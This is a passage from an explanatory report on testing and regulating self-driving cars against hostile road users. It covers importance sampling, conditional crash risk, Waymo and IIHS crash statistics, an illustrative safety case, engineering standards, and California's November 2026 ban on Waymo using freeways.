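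That check is needed because importance sampling can produce an estimate that looks precise but is wrong. If a rare crash with a large weight does not occur in 117 runs, the estimate comes out too low, yet it may still look precise because the crashes that did occur have similar weights. One version of the 2023 training method underestimated the crash rate in simulation, even though it made crashes more frequent during training.

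Feng and colleagues call their estimates "unbiased", meaning that on average they equal the result in their model of ordinary traffic. If the model doesn't match real traffic, the estimates will be wrong too. The experiments covered vehicles and road shape, but not pedestrians or bad weather.

### A frequency that the recordings do not contain

The weights depend on p, the frequency of each movement in recorded traffic. If a hostile manoeuvre never appears in the recordings, p and the weight are both zero, so the crashes it causes add nothing to the estimate, however many there are. The 2021 motorway model also left out drivers who stamp on the brake, because no vehicle in it could brake harder than 4 m/s².

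If ordinary drivers occasionally perform the manoeuvre, the weight is merely too small. In the earlier example of a rare manoeuvre that hostile drivers favoured, it was too small by a factor of about 50.

*Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) also warns that developers who build a car from a database of recorded traffic may fit it too closely to that database, and that a test drawn from the same data would not show how the car behaves in situations missing from the data.

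A better traffic model does not solve this. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a model of traffic at a real roundabout. The model produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, close to the real rate of 1.21, but the paper acknowledges that people may drive differently near a self-driving car and that the model might then need changing. Even a model fitted to traffic around robotaxis would go out of date as people learned how the cars react.

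The effect is easy to calculate:

crash rate = ordinary crash rate + f · c

Here f is how often people try a hostile act and c is the chance that an attempt ends in a crash. Suppose the ordinary rate is 3 crashes per million kilometres, people try the act twice per million kilometres, and a quarter of attempts end in a crash. The total is then 3.5 crashes per million kilometres. If a video makes the act ten times as common, the crashes it causes rise from 0.5 to 5 per million kilometres and the total rises to 8, even though the software has not changed.

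Developers should therefore report c, the *conditional risk*, alongside the overall rate. They can measure it in simulation before anybody tries the act on a road, and it does not rise just because more people try. It may rise if people get better at the act, so developers also need to state how skilfully their simulated attacker drives. Small errors in the controls, for example, defeated most of Acero's attacks.

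A conditional risk also shows how often people can attempt a hostile act before the total risk becomes unacceptable. If the developer accepts 0.1 crashes per million kilometres from an act that causes a crash a quarter of the time, the risk is acceptable only if people try it at most once every 2.5 million kilometres. A company with a fleet on the road can monitor whether attempts exceed that rate. When somebody stands in front of the car, the chance of a forced stop is close to 1 by design, so the developer should report how long the car stays trapped and what gets it moving again.

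### What Waymo's crash record can show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271 million miles (437 million kilometres) in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their number of crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives the figures for pedestrians. The last column is calculated from the others.

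| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Crashes Waymo had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 185 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | about 78 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | about 3 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 86 | 6 or 7 |

With only about three serious crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere between roughly 85 and 99 per cent from chance alone. Clubic notes that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. The comparison covers city streets but not motorways, and Waymo adjusts the human figures by 32 per cent because people do not report every minor injury crash. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be more than 70 per cent.

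The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison using Waymo's mileage figures. Its researchers read 736 federal crash reports from all companies and kept the 22 per cent that described crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer with injuries, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

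Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports several objections. Some critics point out that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of Waymo's advantage may come from automatic emergency braking, which human-driven cars can also have. Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, argues that such summaries can be publicity that plays down unusual cases and traffic jams. David Harkey, president of IIHS, considers the present reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion.

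These objections weaken the comparison with the best human drivers in modern cars more than they weaken the conclusion that Waymo's cars have so far had few injury crashes. That conclusion is relevant to hostile behaviour because the figures count crashes regardless of who caused them, including any that a hostile person provoked. Waymo had about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, so f · c for injury crashes could not have exceeded about 0.7, even if hostile people had caused all of them.

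However, the crash record cannot separate f from c. A rate of 0.1 crashes per million miles could mean that people tried something once in 10 million miles and always succeeded, or that they tried 100 times per million miles and succeeded once in 1,000 attempts. In the first case, the car would be dangerous as soon as the trick became popular, but in the second it would not. To distinguish these cases, we would need Waymo to publish how often people provoke its cars without causing a crash. The crash figures also leave out incidents in which people trap a car without touching it.

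### A safety case for one manoeuvre

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a claim precise enough to be wrong. For aggressive cut-ins on a motorway, a developer might claim:

*On a dry motorway, release 12 avoids a collision with any driver who cuts in within the stated limits.*

The limits describe somebody who wants to provoke the car without being hit hard. The self-driving car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The other driver is at most 5 m/s slower, leaves a gap of at least 20 metres when he finishes moving across, and then brakes at up to 4 m/s².

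The table sketches the argument. The test results are invented.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car has room to stop | With a 0.5-second reaction and braking at 7 m/s², the smallest gap is almost 9 metres | The brakes and tyres can deliver 7 m/s² | Worn tyres or a patch of oil |
| The car copes with varied cut-ins | No collisions in 3,000 random cut-ins within the limits | The simulator models the car correctly | A hostile driver does not choose at random |
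| The car copes with deliberate attacks | Three kinds of search found no collision, and each found a known fault in release 11 | The searches ran for long enough | A different search, or two drivers working together |
| The simulator matches the real car | Delay and braking agreed in 50 track tests | The track is like the road | Glare, darkness and unusual vehicles |
| Braking does not endanger others | The car never braked much harder than it needed to | Drivers behind keep some distance | A driver following very closely |

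The calculation in the first row covers the worst combination within the limits but does not extend far beyond them. If the other driver braked at 6 m/s² instead of 4, a car with the same reaction time and brakes would hit him unless it had begun to slow while he was still moving across. A reviewer should therefore examine the limits as closely as the evidence, since a developer can make almost any claim true by narrowing the limits.

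The 3,000 random cut-ins support a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That rate cannot be multiplied by the number of hostile drivers, because they do not choose gaps and speeds at random, and a narrow range of combinations might defeat the car every time. Evidence about hostile drivers has to come from the searches, but a search that finds no failures does not give a comparable percentage.

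The car's safety check provides limited assurance here because a gap of 20 metres is already below the safe following distance for these speeds. The safety proof assumes that the car is keeping that distance, so it does not apply until the car has restored it.

A safety case also needs conditions for withdrawing the claim. These could include a collision within the limits, or a rise in the number of drivers who brake harder than 4 m/s² after cutting in. The developer would learn about such a rise from the fleet's recordings, possibly before anybody was hurt.

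### A new release needs a new search

All the search evidence in the table comes from release 12, and release 13 has different weights. Release 13 may resist the old attacks but fail against a new one, as Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner did.

Some of the evidence from earlier testing carries over to release 13. The stopping-distance calculation still holds if the brakes, tyres and reaction time are the same, and the track tests may still show that the simulator is accurate. The developer should first replay every old failure, which takes little time and shows whether an old fault has returned, and then has to rerun the random tests and train new adversaries from scratch against the new release.

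Importance sampling greatly reduces the testing needed to repeat the estimate of the ordinary crash rate. Feng and colleagues suggest using test results from the previous model to improve the stand-in models of the car. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) goes further and fits the altered traffic to the particular car under test. A poor fit makes testing take longer but does not make the estimate less accurate, provided the test includes every kind of ordinary behaviour that could cause a crash and runs for long enough. In the 2023 simulations, Feng and colleagues tested a second car in traffic trained for the first, and still needed about 1,000 times fewer runs than in ordinary traffic.

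Experience on the road accumulates too slowly to replace these tests. Waymo added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, a release that stayed in service for six weeks would cover about 23 million miles. At Waymo's average crash rates, it would have about 16 injury crashes and a one in four chance of a serious one. The fleet could move to the next release before anyone could tell whether the last one was worse.

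### Between a safety standard and a security standard

Engineers usually divide the dangers to a car's software between two standards, and hostile behaviour in the street fits neither perfectly.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the system has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed but perform poorly in low sun, or a planner may respond badly to a rare situation. If the woman behind the van steps out and the car misjudges her, that is such a case, whatever her reasons. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, but mainly by the car's own users. Its methods suit accidents and carelessness better than deliberate attempts to find the planner's weak points and exploit them repeatedly.

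ISO/SAE 21434 does deal with attackers, but it covers the cybersecurity of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, from design to disposal. A person who walks into the road does not break into those systems, so the case does not look like a security problem in this sense, and a security team might never consider it. The standard is still useful here because it lets users rate an attack by how much time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment it needs, rather than by how often it has happened. Standing in front of a robotaxi is about as easy as an attack can be on all of these measures.

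ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 are easiest to combine under UL 4600, which sets out what the safety case for a self-driving product should address but leaves the choice of tests and of an acceptable level of risk largely to the developer. A developer could use ISO 21448 to find the situations that the car handles badly, the ratings from ISO/SAE 21434 to judge how easily somebody could create them on purpose, and UL 4600 to check that the argument covers both. IEEE 2846 could provide the assumed limits on other road users' behavior, and ISO 34502 the scenarios. If separate teams are responsible for ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434, however, each may assume that the other is dealing with hostile pedestrians.

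### What the law asks for

The United Nations writes vehicle regulations that many countries, though not the United States, use to approve new models. Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping, but the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, has drafted a much broader regulation for automated driving. It combines a safety case, physical tests, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring once the cars are in service. It allows evidence about hostile behaviour, but the manufacturer and the approval authority still have to decide how much to require.

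Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government said in 2025 that it planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. This benchmark is more demanding than the one in Waymo's comparison, which is an average that includes people driving drunk or looking at a phone. But like other human benchmarks, it does not account for people who provoke robotaxis more often than they provoke human drivers.

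The US federal government does not approve self-driving software before companies put it on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, most of which concern equipment rather than driving decisions. NHTSA acts mainly afterwards, through investigations and recalls. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has also required companies to report crashes. Infobae explains that the order counts any physical contact with a person, vehicle or other property as a crash, and that Waymo reported 797 crashes in six months under this definition. These reports provide a lot of data on contact but very little on cars that people trap or force to brake.

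California requires permits for self-driving cars, and its Department of Motor Vehicles approved new rules on 28 April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a service. California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* reports that cars must complete 50,000 miles in each phase and that the company must submit "a structured safety case".

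The mileage alone is weak evidence that a car is safe. At the human crash rate in the IIHS study, drivers would average 0.2 police-reportable crashes in 50,000 miles, so about four out of five would have none. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a better than one in three chance of completing the distance without a crash. Assurance that the car is safe therefore depends mostly on the safety case and on how critically the DMV reads it.

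The rules also give officials more control over cars in service. Police can cite a company for its cars' traffic violations, and the company must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials can also order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. A second state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), reviews plans for protecting passengers. CPUC (2026) responded in August to Waymo's request for approval of an updated plan as Waymo's service expanded. Such a plan would be a natural place to state what happens when a hostile crowd surrounds an occupied car.

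### Off the Californian freeways

On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman, as saying that Waymo's freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones.

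On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the department cited similar incidents on 18 May. On 6 November, the Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that officers could clear debris when a Waymo tried to get past them. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that several officers blocked it with their vehicles before it stayed back with the other traffic.

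*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) explains that the order applies to Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing. It remains in force until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions in the construction zones on Route 101. The company also stopped driving on freeways in its other markets, but its cars continued to operate on ordinary streets.

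Waymo had already paused its freeway service in May over construction zones, according to Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). It then recalled its robotaxis and resumed the service in the summer. After the November order, it filed two more recalls with NHTSA, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the second recall followed a collision involving an officer directing traffic. Waymo had already sent out a software update for the junction problem but was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes.

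The incidents involved people who acted on the scene without hostile intent. Road workers and police officers control traffic with cones, vehicles and gestures, and the cars did not respond properly. The crash statistics did not reflect this problem, partly because they exclude freeways and partly because the cars in the construction zones hit nobody. The DMV acted on the cars' repeated failures rather than on a crash rate, much as a developer would act on a high conditional risk.

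The remedy could make the cars easier to trap. On Route 101, the cars drove into an area that was closed to traffic, while in Denver a man trapped them by putting out a few cones. A car that obeys every cone and every raised hand is safer for road workers, but a prankster can stop it more easily. Waymo should therefore test the corrected software on both real and false closures before releasing it, and measure how often a car enters a real closure and how long a false one can hold it.
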